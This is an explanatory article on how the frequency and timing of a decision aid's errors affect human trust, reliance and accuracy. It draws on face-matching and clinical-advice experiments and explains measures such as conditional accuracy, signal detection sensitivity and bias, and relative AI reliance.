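# How the frequency and position of a decision aid's errors affect users' trust and accuracy

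## Decision aids, their errors and the two aids compared

A decision aid is a system that suggests an answer to a person who makes the final decision. The answer is usually a label for one case, such as "same person" for a pair of photographs or "positive" for a tissue sample. The person can accept or overrule the label and is responsible for the outcome either way. Hospitals, courts and border agencies use decision aids, all of which sometimes make errors. Researchers study how these errors affect users' trust in the aid, how often users accept its answers, and whether they are more accurate with the aid than without it.

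Electronic passport gates are a familiar example. Software converts the traveller's live face and passport photograph into two strings of numbers, computes how similar they are, and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A human operator watches on a screen to stop impostors the gate would admit and let through rightful holders it rejects. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite official European projections that gates would wrongly accept an impostor on 0.1% of trials and wrongly reject a genuine traveller on 5% to 10%. They add that gates in service had performed worse, and that one operator may have to watch up to seven gates.

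Even a small error rate matters at a busy airport. London's Heathrow Airport handled more than 235,000 international travellers a day in July 2023, so an error rate of 2% would mean some 4,700 misidentified people daily, as Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. The operator who is meant to catch these errors is also, on average, worse at the task than the software. Many of the best face recognition systems exceed 99.9% accuracy on good images, while the average person errs on 10% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces, according to Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Operators can therefore improve on the software only by overruling it selectively, because overruling it at will would add more errors than it removed.

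### One trial, two procedures

Laboratory studies reduce this work to trials. In each trial, one participant judges one item once. Experimenters usually run trials in one of two ways.

In the concurrent procedure, the label appears together with the item. Carragher and colleagues showed participants two faces and asked whether they showed the same person or two different people. Below the question was the line "Facial Recognition System Says:", followed by SAME or DIFFERENT. The faces stayed on the screen until the participant chose "same" or "different". Each participant had already judged 40 other pairs without labels, which provided the unaided baseline. Ideally, the baseline is unaided accuracy on the same items, but this study used a different set of equal difficulty.

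In the sequential procedure, participants give their own answer before they see the aid's. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment that used this procedure. Participants saw a pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, then answered on a six-point scale from definitely the same person to definitely different people. The aid's label then appeared, and participants could keep or change their answer before making it final.

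The choice of procedure affects how directly an experimenter can observe the label's influence. Suppose the label reads "same" and the user answers "same". In the concurrent procedure, the experimenter can't tell from that trial whether the user followed the label or reached the same answer alone, and so has to compare sets of trials with the baseline. The sequential procedure records the user's first answer before the label appears, so a later switch from "different" to "same" is fairly direct evidence that the label influenced the user. This is probably why sequential designs are more common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers, of which 20 used a sequential procedure and 4 a concurrent one, with some using both.

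Asking participants for a first answer, though, changes the behaviour under study. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in mock criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system, and varied only whether its assessment came before or after the participant's own judgement. Wrong assessments lowered accuracy more when they came first. A gate operator sees the software's verdict from the start, so experiments that ask for a first answer may well understate how often operators accept a wrong one.

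Experiments also differ in whether they give feedback, which means telling the participant the right answer after a trial. Carragher and colleagues gave none after the practice examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, gave it after each of the 400 trials in a session. Without feedback, users don't find out about errors they failed to notice, so an aid can seem flawless even after misleading them several times.

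### Errors of the aid, errors of the user

Aid accuracy is the share of items that the aid labels correctly. Hua and colleagues used an aid that was right on 72 of 78 face pairs, or 92.3%. An aid can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, which medical writers call a false positive, reports a target that is absent. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report a target that is present. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) gives an example in which a miss is more serious than a false alarm. Software that checks for wrongly filled prescriptions causes a minor disruption when it flags a correct one, but may let the wrong pills reach a patient when it misses an error.

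Whether an error is called a miss or a false positive depends on what counts as the target. For an officer looking for impostors, it is a miss when a gate admits one. Many face-matching researchers, including Kokje and colleagues, treat a matching pair as the target, so the same error is a false positive.

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This standard definition comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Researchers usually measure trust with a rating, for example from 0 to 10. Adoption is the behaviour of giving the aid's answer as one's final answer, especially after first choosing a different one.

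Users can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to adopt an aid's label. Overreliance means adopting a wrong label that one could have rejected, such as giving up a correct "different" for the aid's wrong "same". Underreliance means rejecting a right label that one should have adopted, such as sticking with a wrong "different" after seeing the aid's correct "same". Published rates of the two should be compared with care, because they have different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with AI help, reports underreliance on 3.9% of the occasions when the AI could have helped and overreliance on 1.7% of the occasions when the humans had started out correct.

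Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the user was wrong to begin with. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced a newer convention that counts only cases where the user abandoned a right answer. The newer convention seems better for measuring harm, since a user who would have erred anyway loses nothing by agreeing with the aid. However, it requires users to answer before they see the advice, so researchers cannot apply it to single trials in a concurrent experiment.

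### How trust and adoption can part

Users can follow a decision aid's advice even when they have little trust in it. For example, a border officer might be checking a passport with a blurred, nine-year-old photograph, using software that has made two blunders that evening. He would rate his trust in the software at 3 out of 10, but he cannot tell whether the photograph shows the traveller. When the software labels them the "same person", he waves the traveller through, because a source he distrusts is still better than none.

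Wickens and Dixon coined the phrase "concrete life preserver" for an aid that people keep relying on in a hard task even when they would do better without it, as Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) recall in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. People do not always respond to hard tasks this way. In the 2025 paper's ship-steering experiment, participants followed the aid less on the harder problems, apparently because it erred more often there and lost their trust.

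The gap between trust and acceptance also appears when both are measured in the same people. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 fictional cases with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of them. The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). That count may be too low, because the researchers scored 50 missing responses as rejections. It is unclear why the clinicians accepted advice that they rated poorly. They may have lacked a better idea, like the officer, or their doubts may have been too mild to act on.

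Of 160 face-matching participants tested by Carragher and colleagues, 30 said before the aided phase that they did not trust the system to help them. Their accuracy still rose by a median of 6.25 percentage points once the labels appeared, compared with 10 points for those who did trust it. The participants who distrusted the system presumably followed some of its labels.

Trust ratings partly predict whether users adopt an aid's advice, but they are a poor substitute for recording what users do. In the validation study for *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026), 146 people had first disagreed with the AI about how urgently a patient needed care. Their trust ratings correlated with switching to the AI's answer at r = 0.35, or about 12% of the variance. Pharmer and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found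 that people who trusted automation more did not depend on it significantly more. It also found that changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

### Two aids over sixty trials

Two hypothetical aids each label 60 items, with two possible answers per item. The first makes three scattered errors, meaning errors that follow no pattern a user could learn. The second makes ten errors, all on one recognisable kind of item, which it gets wrong every time.

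| | Three-error aid | Ten-error aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in 60 trials | 3 | 10 |
| Aid accuracy | 95% | 83.3% |
| Where the errors fall | Scattered | On all 10 items of one kind |
| Score of a user who adopts every label | 57 | 50 |
| Score of a user who reverses the label on that kind and adopts the rest | No such kind exists | 60 |

The bottom two rows favor different aids. The three-error aid is clearly better for a user who simply follows the labels, but a user who spots the pattern in the ten-error aid's mistakes can do as well as with a perfect aid, because its labels are right on 50 items and reliably wrong on the other 10. No comparable rule identifies the three-error aid's mistakes, so its user has to catch each one separately.

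Both have counterparts in laboratory studies. The aid of Carragher and colleagues also had an accuracy of 95%, with 2 errors in 40 trials. Where the real software had made too few mistakes, the researchers added errors on the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to its threshold. A participant who saw two wrong labels in a session could hardly detect this pattern, so to the user the errors were scattered.

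The ten-error aid is based on an experiment in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), which builds on their earlier *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants played clinicians and sorted images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to whether most cells were dark or light. The images came in six mixtures, from 80% dark and 20% light to the reverse, with ten images of each. An orange or blue label above each image gave the aid's recommendation. The aid was right on five of the mixtures and wrong on all ten images with 40% dark and 60% light cells. These errors were entirely item-specific, and participants could see them just by looking at the cells.

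### Two senses of "specific trials"

The phrase "errs on specific trials" can mean that an aid errs at chosen positions in the sequence, such as the third trial or the last twenty, regardless of the item shown. It can also mean that the aid errs on chosen kinds of item, whenever they appear.

The position of errors matters because a user's experience of the aid builds up over the trials. If two of the three-error aid's mistakes come within the first ten trials, a user who notices them has seen an aid that is right 80% of the time. If all three come after trial 40, the same user first sees forty correct labels in a row. The aid's accuracy over the whole session is 95% in both cases. In their third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann removed every wrong label from the first two of three blocks so that participants would come to rely on the labels before the errors began. Agudo and colleagues gave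 two correct assessments and then a wrong one. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a literature review, finds little research on the timing of errors, with contrasting results.

The kind of item also matters because it determines whether there is anything to learn and whether the user can see the error without help.

One experiment can involve both senses at once. Vicente and Matute tied the errors to the 40/60 images and shuffled the order of trials for each participant, but kept those images out of the first ten trials to prevent a bad first impression of the aid. Every participant therefore saw ten correct labels first, and after that the aid was wrong in one of every five trials on average. Any effect they found is an effect of item-specific errors that follow a run of correct labels, and the result might have been different if the same errors had been possible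 from trial 1.

### Why a plain comparison of the two aids falls short

Suppose a researcher gives the three-error aid to one group and the ten-error aid to another, and the first group adopts a larger share of the wrong labels. The frequency of errors could explain this result, because people may have stopped checking an aid that was so rarely wrong. The position of the errors could also explain it, because users of the ten-error aid may have learned which items to watch, as they would have with fewer errors. The opposite result would be no easier to interpret, since the scattered errors might have fallen on easier items.

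The aids can also differ in the type of error they make. Under either version of Vicente and Matute's instructions, all ten errors were of one type, so each participant saw only false positives or only false negatives, whereas three scattered errors could include both. The aids also provide different amounts of data for conditional accuracy, which is the user's accuracy computed separately for correctly and incorrectly labelled items. For incorrectly labelled items, each person gives ten answers with one aid and only three with the other. To separate the effects of frequency and position, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed, for instance by adding an aid that makes ten scattered errors.

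## Comparing accuracy on correctly and incorrectly labelled items

A user's overall accuracy with a decision aid is a weighted average of two conditional accuracies. Let r be the aid's accuracy, a_c the user's accuracy on correctly labelled items, and a_w the user's accuracy on incorrectly labelled items. Then:

overall accuracy = r × a_c + (1 − r) × a_w

Overall accuracy is the average of a user's accuracy on correctly and incorrectly labelled items, weighted by the share of items in each set. It is therefore a poor measure of how people handle an aid's errors. Suppose two users of a 95% accurate aid both score 90% on the correctly labelled items, but one catches every wrong label and the other catches none. Their overall scores are 90.5% and 85.5%, a difference of only five points, which a small study could easily miss.

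### When a user improves on the aid

A user who adopts every label scores exactly r. To do better, the user needs r × a_c + (1 − r) × a_w to exceed r. Moving the first term to the other side gives a break-even rule:

(1 − r) × a_w > r × (1 − a_c)

With two possible answers per item, the left side is the share of all items on which the user corrects a wrong label, and the right side is the share on which the user overturns a correct one. If r is 0.95 and a_w is 0.5, the left side is 0.025, so 1 − a_c has to stay below 0.025 / 0.95, or 2.6%. For a user who corrects half of the aid's mistakes, the limit is therefore about one overturned label in every 38 correct ones. People usually make errors on 10% to 30% of unfamiliar faces, so an operator who ignored the labels would exceed that limit several times over.

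When an aid is less accurate, users can overturn more of its correct labels and still match its accuracy. A user who corrects five of the ten errors made by the ten-error aid can overturn up to five of its fifty correct labels, or 10%, and still match it. This is hardly an advantage of the aid, since it is easier to beat only because its own score is lower.

Being more accurate than the aid is also different from being more accurate than one would be without it. Let b_c and b_w be the user's unaided accuracies on the correctly and incorrectly labelled items. The aid improves overall accuracy when r × (a_c − b_c) is larger than (1 − r) × (b_w − a_w). If the aid is 95% accurate, a gain of one point on the correctly labelled items offsets a loss of 19 points on the others. Users can therefore do much worse on the items the aid gets wrong and still be more accurate overall than they were alone.

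Knowing how often a user follows the aid doesn't answer either question. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right on 66.7% of items and a user who follows it on 66.7% of items. The user scores 100% if all the rejected labels are wrong and 33.3% if they are all correct. The range is narrower for an accurate aid that people nearly always follow, but someone who adopts 57 of the three-error aid's 60 labels could still score as low as 54 or as high as 60.

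### Why the raw gap misleads

Subtracting a_w from a_c often overstates the influence of the labels, because the items that an aid gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well. For example, a blurred passport photograph is hard for both the software and the officer.

Suppose people without an aid score 80% on the items the aid would label correctly and 60% on the items it would label incorrectly. With the labels, they score 88% and 50%. The gap between the two sets is now 38 points, but 20 of those points come from item difficulty. The labels account for the other 18, with a gain of 8 points on the first set and a loss of 10 on the second. Without the unaided baseline, a researcher would attribute all 38 points to the labels and report about twice their true effect.

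The same figures show that users can be more accurate with the aid than without it, yet less accurate than the aid alone. If the aid is 95% accurate, users' overall accuracy rises from 79% without it to 86.1% with it, which is still almost nine points below the aid's own accuracy. They overturn 12% of the correct labels, but users who catch half the wrong labels can overturn at most 2.6% of the correct ones if they are to match the aid.

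Subtracting percentages also has a weakness, because the largest possible change depends on the starting score. People who already score 80% can gain at most 20 points, while people who score 60% can lose up to 60. The 10-point loss is larger than the 8-point gain in percentage points, but the gain is 40% of the largest possible gain and the loss is only a sixth of the largest possible loss.

Researchers can control for item difficulty in two main ways. They can measure unaided accuracy separately on the correctly and incorrectly labelled items, or they can rotate the labels so that each item is labelled correctly for some participants and incorrectly for others. Rotation makes the two sets equally hard on average, but it also removes the tendency of real aids to err on hard items. It therefore estimates the effect of a wrong label on a typical item, which may differ from the effect of a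 real aid's errors.

### Three face-matching experiments

Fysh and Bindemann combined rotation with a form of baseline. In each of their three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, each made up of a student ID photograph and a controlled portrait. Only 15 pairs were mismatches, because impostors are rare at real borders. A coloured label in the corner read "same", "different" or "unresolved". It was correct on 60% of trials, incorrect on 20% and "unresolved" on the other 20%, where participants had to decide without help. Across 15 versions of the task, every pair appeared equally often with each kind of label.

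The first two experiments differed only in the instructions. Participants in both knew that most but not all of the labels were correct. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second to check each pair carefully before answering.

| Accuracy | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (ignore labels), matching pairs | 81% | 76% | 72% |
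| Experiment 1, mismatching pairs | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 (check labels), matching pairs | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Experiment 2, mismatching pairs | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students in Experiment 1 couldn't ignore the labels entirely. Their accuracy was significantly higher with correct labels than with incorrect ones, although neither condition differed significantly from the neutral "unresolved" label. The labels had more influence in Experiment 2, where the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect labels was 19 points on matching pairs and 22 points on mismatching pairs. Compared with the neutral condition, correct labels raised accuracy on matching pairs by 11 points and incorrect labels lowered it by 8, while on mismatching pairs, which represent impostors, correct labels raised accuracy by only 1 point and incorrect labels lowered it by 21.

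"Unresolved" may not be a neutral label. Participants could take it as a hint that the pair is difficult or that something is wrong with it, and examine it more closely than an unlabelled pair. If so, the true unaided baseline is somewhat lower than the values in the middle column.

The accuracy identity gives a more favourable view of Experiment 2 than the losses alone. Excluding the "unresolved" trials, the labels were right 75% of the time. Participants' scores, weighted by the number of trials of each type, were about 84% on correctly labelled pairs, 65% on incorrectly labelled pairs and 79% overall. They scored 74% on the "unresolved" pairs, so they did better with the labels than without them. They also did better than the labels alone, but only because the labels were poor. If the aid had been 95% accurate and the two conditional accuracies had stayed the same, participants would have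 scored 83%, 12 points lower than if they had adopted every label.

Fysh and Bindemann suspected that early encounters with obviously wrong labels had made participants wary, so Experiment 3 had no incorrect labels in its first two blocks of 70 trials. To encourage compliance further, they gave feedback after each answer in the first block, while the faces and the label were still on the screen. The third block had incorrect labels in the usual proportion and no feedback. In that block, accuracy was lower with incorrect labels than with correct ones, by 25 points on matching pairs and 39 points on mismatching pairs.

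In this block, participants were significantly less accurate on incorrectly labelled pairs than those in Experiment 1, and accuracy in Experiment 2 fell between the two. Accuracy on correctly labelled pairs was about the same in all three experiments. Greater compliance seems to have reduced accuracy on incorrectly labelled pairs without measurably improving it on correctly labelled ones.

The cause of this loss of accuracy is harder to identify. Participants received the feedback and the run of correct labels together, so either could be responsible. The comparison is also between the last block of one experiment and the whole of another, and people get worse at spotting mismatches over a long session. The feedback would also have taught participants that nearly all the pairs matched. Accuracy on "unresolved" mismatches fell as low as 40% in Experiment 3, compared with 63% and 69% in the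 earlier experiments, which suggests that participants became generally more inclined to answer "same", even where no label encouraged it. Each participant saw only one incorrectly labelled mismatch in the third block, so the 39-point figure depends on 30 answers.

### A small average gain among dermatologists

In a sequential experiment, the participants' first answers provide the baseline, so no neutral label is needed. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The AI's advice then appeared on a second scale beside the first, and the dermatologists could revise their answers. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was right on 19 of the 24 images, but they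 didn't find out which ones until the end.

On average, the advice made almost no difference, raising accuracy by one percentage point. The counts that Küper and colleagues report for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer make it possible to split this average:

| | Correct advice (4,237 decisions) | Incorrect advice (1,115 decisions) | All (5,352 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
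| First answer right | 67.3% | 51.0% | 63.9% |
| Final answer right | 70.5% | 43.9% | 64.9% |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 points where the advice was correct and fell by 7 where it was incorrect. The fall was more than twice as large, but correct advice was nearly four times as common, so they gained 133 right answers and lost 79. If accuracy had changed by the same amounts with an aid that was right on fewer than about seven images in ten, these doctors would have become less accurate overall.

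The gap between the two sets was 26.5 points after the advice, but 16 of those points were already there in the first answers. Küper and colleagues chose the five misclassified images at random, but random choice balances difficulty only over many items, and a set of five can easily turn out to be hard. The dermatologists probably all saw the same five, because if each had received a different random set, the differences would have largely cancelled out over 223 people. The researchers recommend that future studies control the difficulty of cases.

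These doctors fell well short of the break-even rule. They were right on 490 incorrectly labelled decisions and wrong on 1,251 correctly labelled ones. If they had adopted every recommendation, their accuracy would have been 79%. Dermatologists with more than five years of practice gained about as little from the advice as those with less.

### What signal detection adds

Two different faults can produce the same low a_w. A user may be unable to tell wrong labels from right ones, or may be able to tell them apart to some extent but accept nearly all of them anyway. Signal detection theory distinguishes these faults by using separate measures for sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and bias, the general tendency to give one response rather than the other.

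Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to advice. Here a hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following incorrect advice, so the terms describe the user's response and not the aid's errors. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) close to 1. A d′ of zero means the user follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the user tends to accept advice, and a positive c means the user tends to reject it.

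Two hypothetical users show how little the catching of errors may tell on its own:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels adopted | 90% | 99% |
| Wrong labels adopted | 50% | 85% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Bias (c) | −0.64 | −1.68 |
| Overall accuracy, aid right on 95% | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| Overall accuracy, aid right on 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Overall accuracy, aid right on 50% | 70.0% | 57.0% |

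The users are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. User B catches less than a third as many errors but is still more accurate overall with either of the better aids, so a low a_w doesn't by itself indicate poor judgement. With an aid that is right only half the time, catching so few errors hurts User B's overall accuracy.

The best bias depends on stakes as well as on error rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI work as the detection of errors, and gives a formula for the threshold at which a checker should overturn an answer:

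β* = [Pr(right) / Pr(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

The threshold β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the label is wrong than if it is right to justify overturning the label. V_CR is the value of leaving a correct label alone, and C_FA is the cost of overturning one. V_H is the value of correcting a wrong label, and C_M is the cost of missing one. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, β* is 19 for an aid that is 95% accurate and 5 for one that is right on 50 of 60 items. If an officer considers missing an error 19 times as serious as overturning a correct label, β* for the 95% accurate aid falls to 1, and any evidence that favours an error is enough to overturn the label.

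The formulas for d′ and c give no finite value when a user catches all of the wrong labels or none, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and to do the same for false alarms. This makes the values finite, but users who catch every mistake then get different sensitivities depending on how many errors the aid made. Catching all three of the three-error aid's mistakes gives a corrected hit rate of 3.5/4, or 87.5%, while catching all ten of the other aid's mistakes gives 10.5/11, or 95.5%.

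#### Sensitivity to faces and sensitivity to advice

Researchers can also apply the theory to the items themselves, with a matching pair as the target. They can then test whether a label helps people distinguish matches from mismatches or just makes one answer more likely. According to the model in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best user of an aid keeps two thresholds and reports a target more readily when the aid has reported one.

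The group averages from Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment fit this description. When the label was "same", participants answered "same" to 85% of the matching pairs and 52% of the mismatching ones, which gives a d′ of 0.99 and a c of −0.54. The rates were 66% and 30% with "different", for a d′ of 0.94 and a c of 0.06. They were 74% and 31% with "unresolved", for a d′ of 1.14 and a c of −0.07. Sensitivity (d′) barely changed, and if anything was a little lower with a definite label. Bias (c) shifted almost entirely when the label was "same".

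There may have been a good reason for that. With so few mismatches in the set, each participant saw 120 "same" labels, of which 117 were right, and 48 "different" labels, of which only 9 were right. Both kinds of label carried some information, since a "different" label raised the chance of a mismatch from 7% to 19%, but treating them as equally reliable would have been a serious mistake. The overall accuracy of 75% doesn't show this difference, and neither do a_c and a_w unless the researcher reports them separately for each type of item.

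When the target is correct advice, d′ can be high even for a user who ignores the aid. Someone who never looks at the labels and judges every item with 80% accuracy will agree with 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. To isolate the response to advice, Berger and colleagues therefore calculate H and F only for cases where the user's own answer differed from the AI's.

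This analysis covered ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% if it was incorrect. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were only slightly able to tell correct advice from incorrect and strongly favoured their own answers.

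Bias and poor discrimination call for different remedies. In one dataset, people distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have gained just by accepting more of its advice. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative with 88% accuracy, slightly better than the AI's 84%. Their bias was close to neutral, so improvement had to come mainly from better discrimination.

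### Measures that count only disagreements

Many researchers reach the same distinction without signal detection, by counting what happens after a disagreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) pairs overreliance and underreliance with their correct counterparts: keeping a right first answer after wrong advice, and giving up a wrong one after right advice. Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the newer convention for overreliance, turn these four outcomes into two ratios:

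- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that users keep after wrong advice.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that users correct after right advice.

Both would equal 1 for a perfect user. In the terms of signal detection, RAIR is the hit rate H, and RSR is 1 − F. They also connect unaided and aided accuracy, provided that users never change an answer that the advice confirms:

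a_c = b_c + (1 − b_c) × RAIR

a_w = b_w × RSR

The dermatologists had a RAIR of 10.0% and an RSR of 85.6%. Calculating accuracy from these rates and their unaided scores gives 70.6% and 43.7%, compared with the observed 70.5% and 43.9%. The small differences come from nine decisions in which the doctor's first answer and the advice were both right but the final answer was wrong, or both were wrong but the final answer was right.

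Raees and Papangelis found that the field has not settled on one approach. Of the 22 papers in their review, ten used the older convention for overreliance and ten used RAIR and RSR or close relatives. The other two followed Cabitza and colleagues, who name all eight combinations of right and wrong first answer, advice and final answer, including those in which the user and the AI agree. The choice makes an enormous difference. Here are several of these measures for the same dermatologists:

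| Measure | Decisions counted | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, older convention (1 − a_w) | 1,115 with wrong advice | 56.1% | Whether the doctor was wrong already |
| Overreliance, newer convention (1 − RSR) | 569 with a right first answer and wrong advice | 14.4% | Wrong first answers that wrong advice may have reinforced |
| RAIR | 1,384 with a wrong first answer and right advice | 10.0% | Harm from wrong advice |
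| Share of disagreements in which the doctor switched | 1,953 disagreements | 11.3% | Whether switching was a good idea |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 1,953 disagreements | 32.1% | Whether the mistakes came from too much or too little reliance |

A reader could learn from one paper that these doctors overrelied on the AI more than half the time and from another that they did so one time in seven, and both figures would be correct. The last row may be the most informative, because always siding with the AI in a disagreement would have raised accuracy from 32% to 71%.

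The doctors gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice but only 10.0% of their wrong answers after right advice. This implies a slightly negative d′, which, taken at face value, means they were worse than chance at judging when to follow the advice. The scoring probably explains part of this result. Küper and colleagues counted any answer from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a doctor who placed a benign lesion at 35, saw wrong advice and moved to 45 counts as misled, even though 45 still leans towards benign. A doctor who placed the same lesion at 70, saw correct advice and moved to 45 counts as not having benefited.

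The weight of advice measure avoids the cut-off. It divides how far the user moved by the distance between their first answer and the advice, so 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. On this measure, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice, the opposite of what their switching rates suggest. But weight of advice doesn't show whether a movement changed the decision, and a shift from 5 to 15 may matter less to a patient than one from 45 to 55.

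Dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, and those with longer experience showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that the doctors differed in their willingness to take advice, whether correct or incorrect, rather than in their ability to judge it. Reporting RAIR alone would have made trust appear wholly beneficial.

#### What happens when the user and the aid agree

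The disagreement measures exclude a lot of data. About 64% of the dermatologists' decisions involved a first answer and advice that were both right or both wrong, and the average disagreement rate in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets was around 33%. The exclusion is deliberate, because when the user and the AI agree, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the user would have followed different advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that it differs from the human's, and treats reliance as undefined when the two are the same.

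Advice that agrees with a doctor's wrong answer can still do harm. Of the 546 decisions on which both the doctor's first answer and the advice were wrong, only three ended up right. Some of the doctors might have reconsidered if the AI had contradicted them or given no advice, but neither RAIR nor RSR measures this effect.

In the question-answering tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, each team received answers from two AI systems, so one could confirm the team's answer while the other contradicted it. With this help, accuracy rose from 42.8% for the teams' first answers to 81.7% for their final ones. Underreliance was low overall, but it was common when the team was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other had the right answer. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these 31 cases, which account for about half of all missed opportunities.

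Overreliance was similarly concentrated in the 62 cases where neither AI system agreed with the team's right first answer. Teams gave up the right answer in 12.9% of those cases, compared with 1.7% of all 666 cases where their first answer was right. The overall rate was low partly because at least one system usually confirmed the right answer, and partly because teams usually kept it even when neither did. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because the denominators for the two kinds of error add up to 1,664, but the tournament had only 1,440 such decisions.

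Open questions also change what a_w means. When a task has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong label is right. A quiz team that rejects a wrong suggestion still has to find the right answer, so its a_w depends on knowledge as well as scepticism. The accuracy identity still holds, but a team can have a low a_w without having followed bad advice.

Even when users answer each item twice, RAIR and RSR don't fully remove the effect of item difficulty. RAIR uses items that the user first got wrong and RSR uses items that the user first got right, so the two measures cover different items, and these vary from person to person. A skilled user contributes few trials to RAIR, and those are likely to be unusually hard. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave task difficulty out of their measures of reliance, and that few track how reliance develops over repeated use.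 Selecting items this way also leaves less data. With the three-error aid, a user who would be right alone on two of the three wrongly labelled items contributes only two trials to RSR.

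## Measuring responses to an aid that seldom errs

The more accurate an aid is, the less data a study collects on how people handle its errors. If the aid is right on 95% of items and a participant judges 40, only two are labelled incorrectly. That participant's accuracy on incorrectly labelled items (a_w) can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, whereas accuracy on the 38 correctly labelled items (a_c) can take 39 values.

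### Two trials against thirty-eight

The standard error is the typical distance between a score on a limited number of trials and the score the same person would get over an endless run of similar ones. For a true accuracy p and n trials:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For someone who catches half of the aid's errors in the long run, the standard error on two trials is 35 percentage points. On 38 trials it would be 8 points, or 5 points at 90% accuracy, which is more typical of correctly labelled items. To estimate one person's a_w with a standard error of 10 points, a researcher needs 25 wrong labels, which means 500 trials with a 95% accurate aid. Separate estimates for wrong "same" and wrong "different" labels would take at least twice as many trials.

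Averaging over many participants helps. Combining the averages that Carragher and colleagues report for the participants who trusted their face-matching system and those who didn't gives these figures for all 160:

| Accuracy | 38 pairs the system labels correctly | 2 pairs it labels incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 82.5% | 77.7% |
| With labels | 93.2% | 55.5% |

Accuracy fell twice as far on the wrongly labelled pairs as it rose on the others, but overall accuracy rose by 9 points because so few pairs were wrongly labelled. The 55.5% is based on 320 answers, with a standard error of just under 3 points.

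Comparisons between subgroups are much less certain. Participants who trusted the system judged an average of 1.06 of the two wrongly labelled pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for those who didn't. This is a difference of 13.5 percentage points in accuracy, but the distrusting group had only 30 people, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 27 points. Carragher and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, which seems right.

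Two trials reveal almost nothing about individuals. The number of errors that trusting participants caught had a standard deviation of 0.67. If they had all had the same 53% chance of catching each error, it would have been about 0.71 by chance alone. They may well have differed in their ability to spot wrong labels, but their scores provide no evidence of this.

Fifteen participants were right on all 40 aided pairs, and Carragher and colleagues suggest that some people may be particularly well suited to working with such systems. These participants clearly did well to leave the 38 correct labels alone. But only two labels were wrong, and someone with the average catch rate would catch both 31% of the time. It would take more errors to establish whether the perfect scorers were also unusually good at spotting wrong labels.

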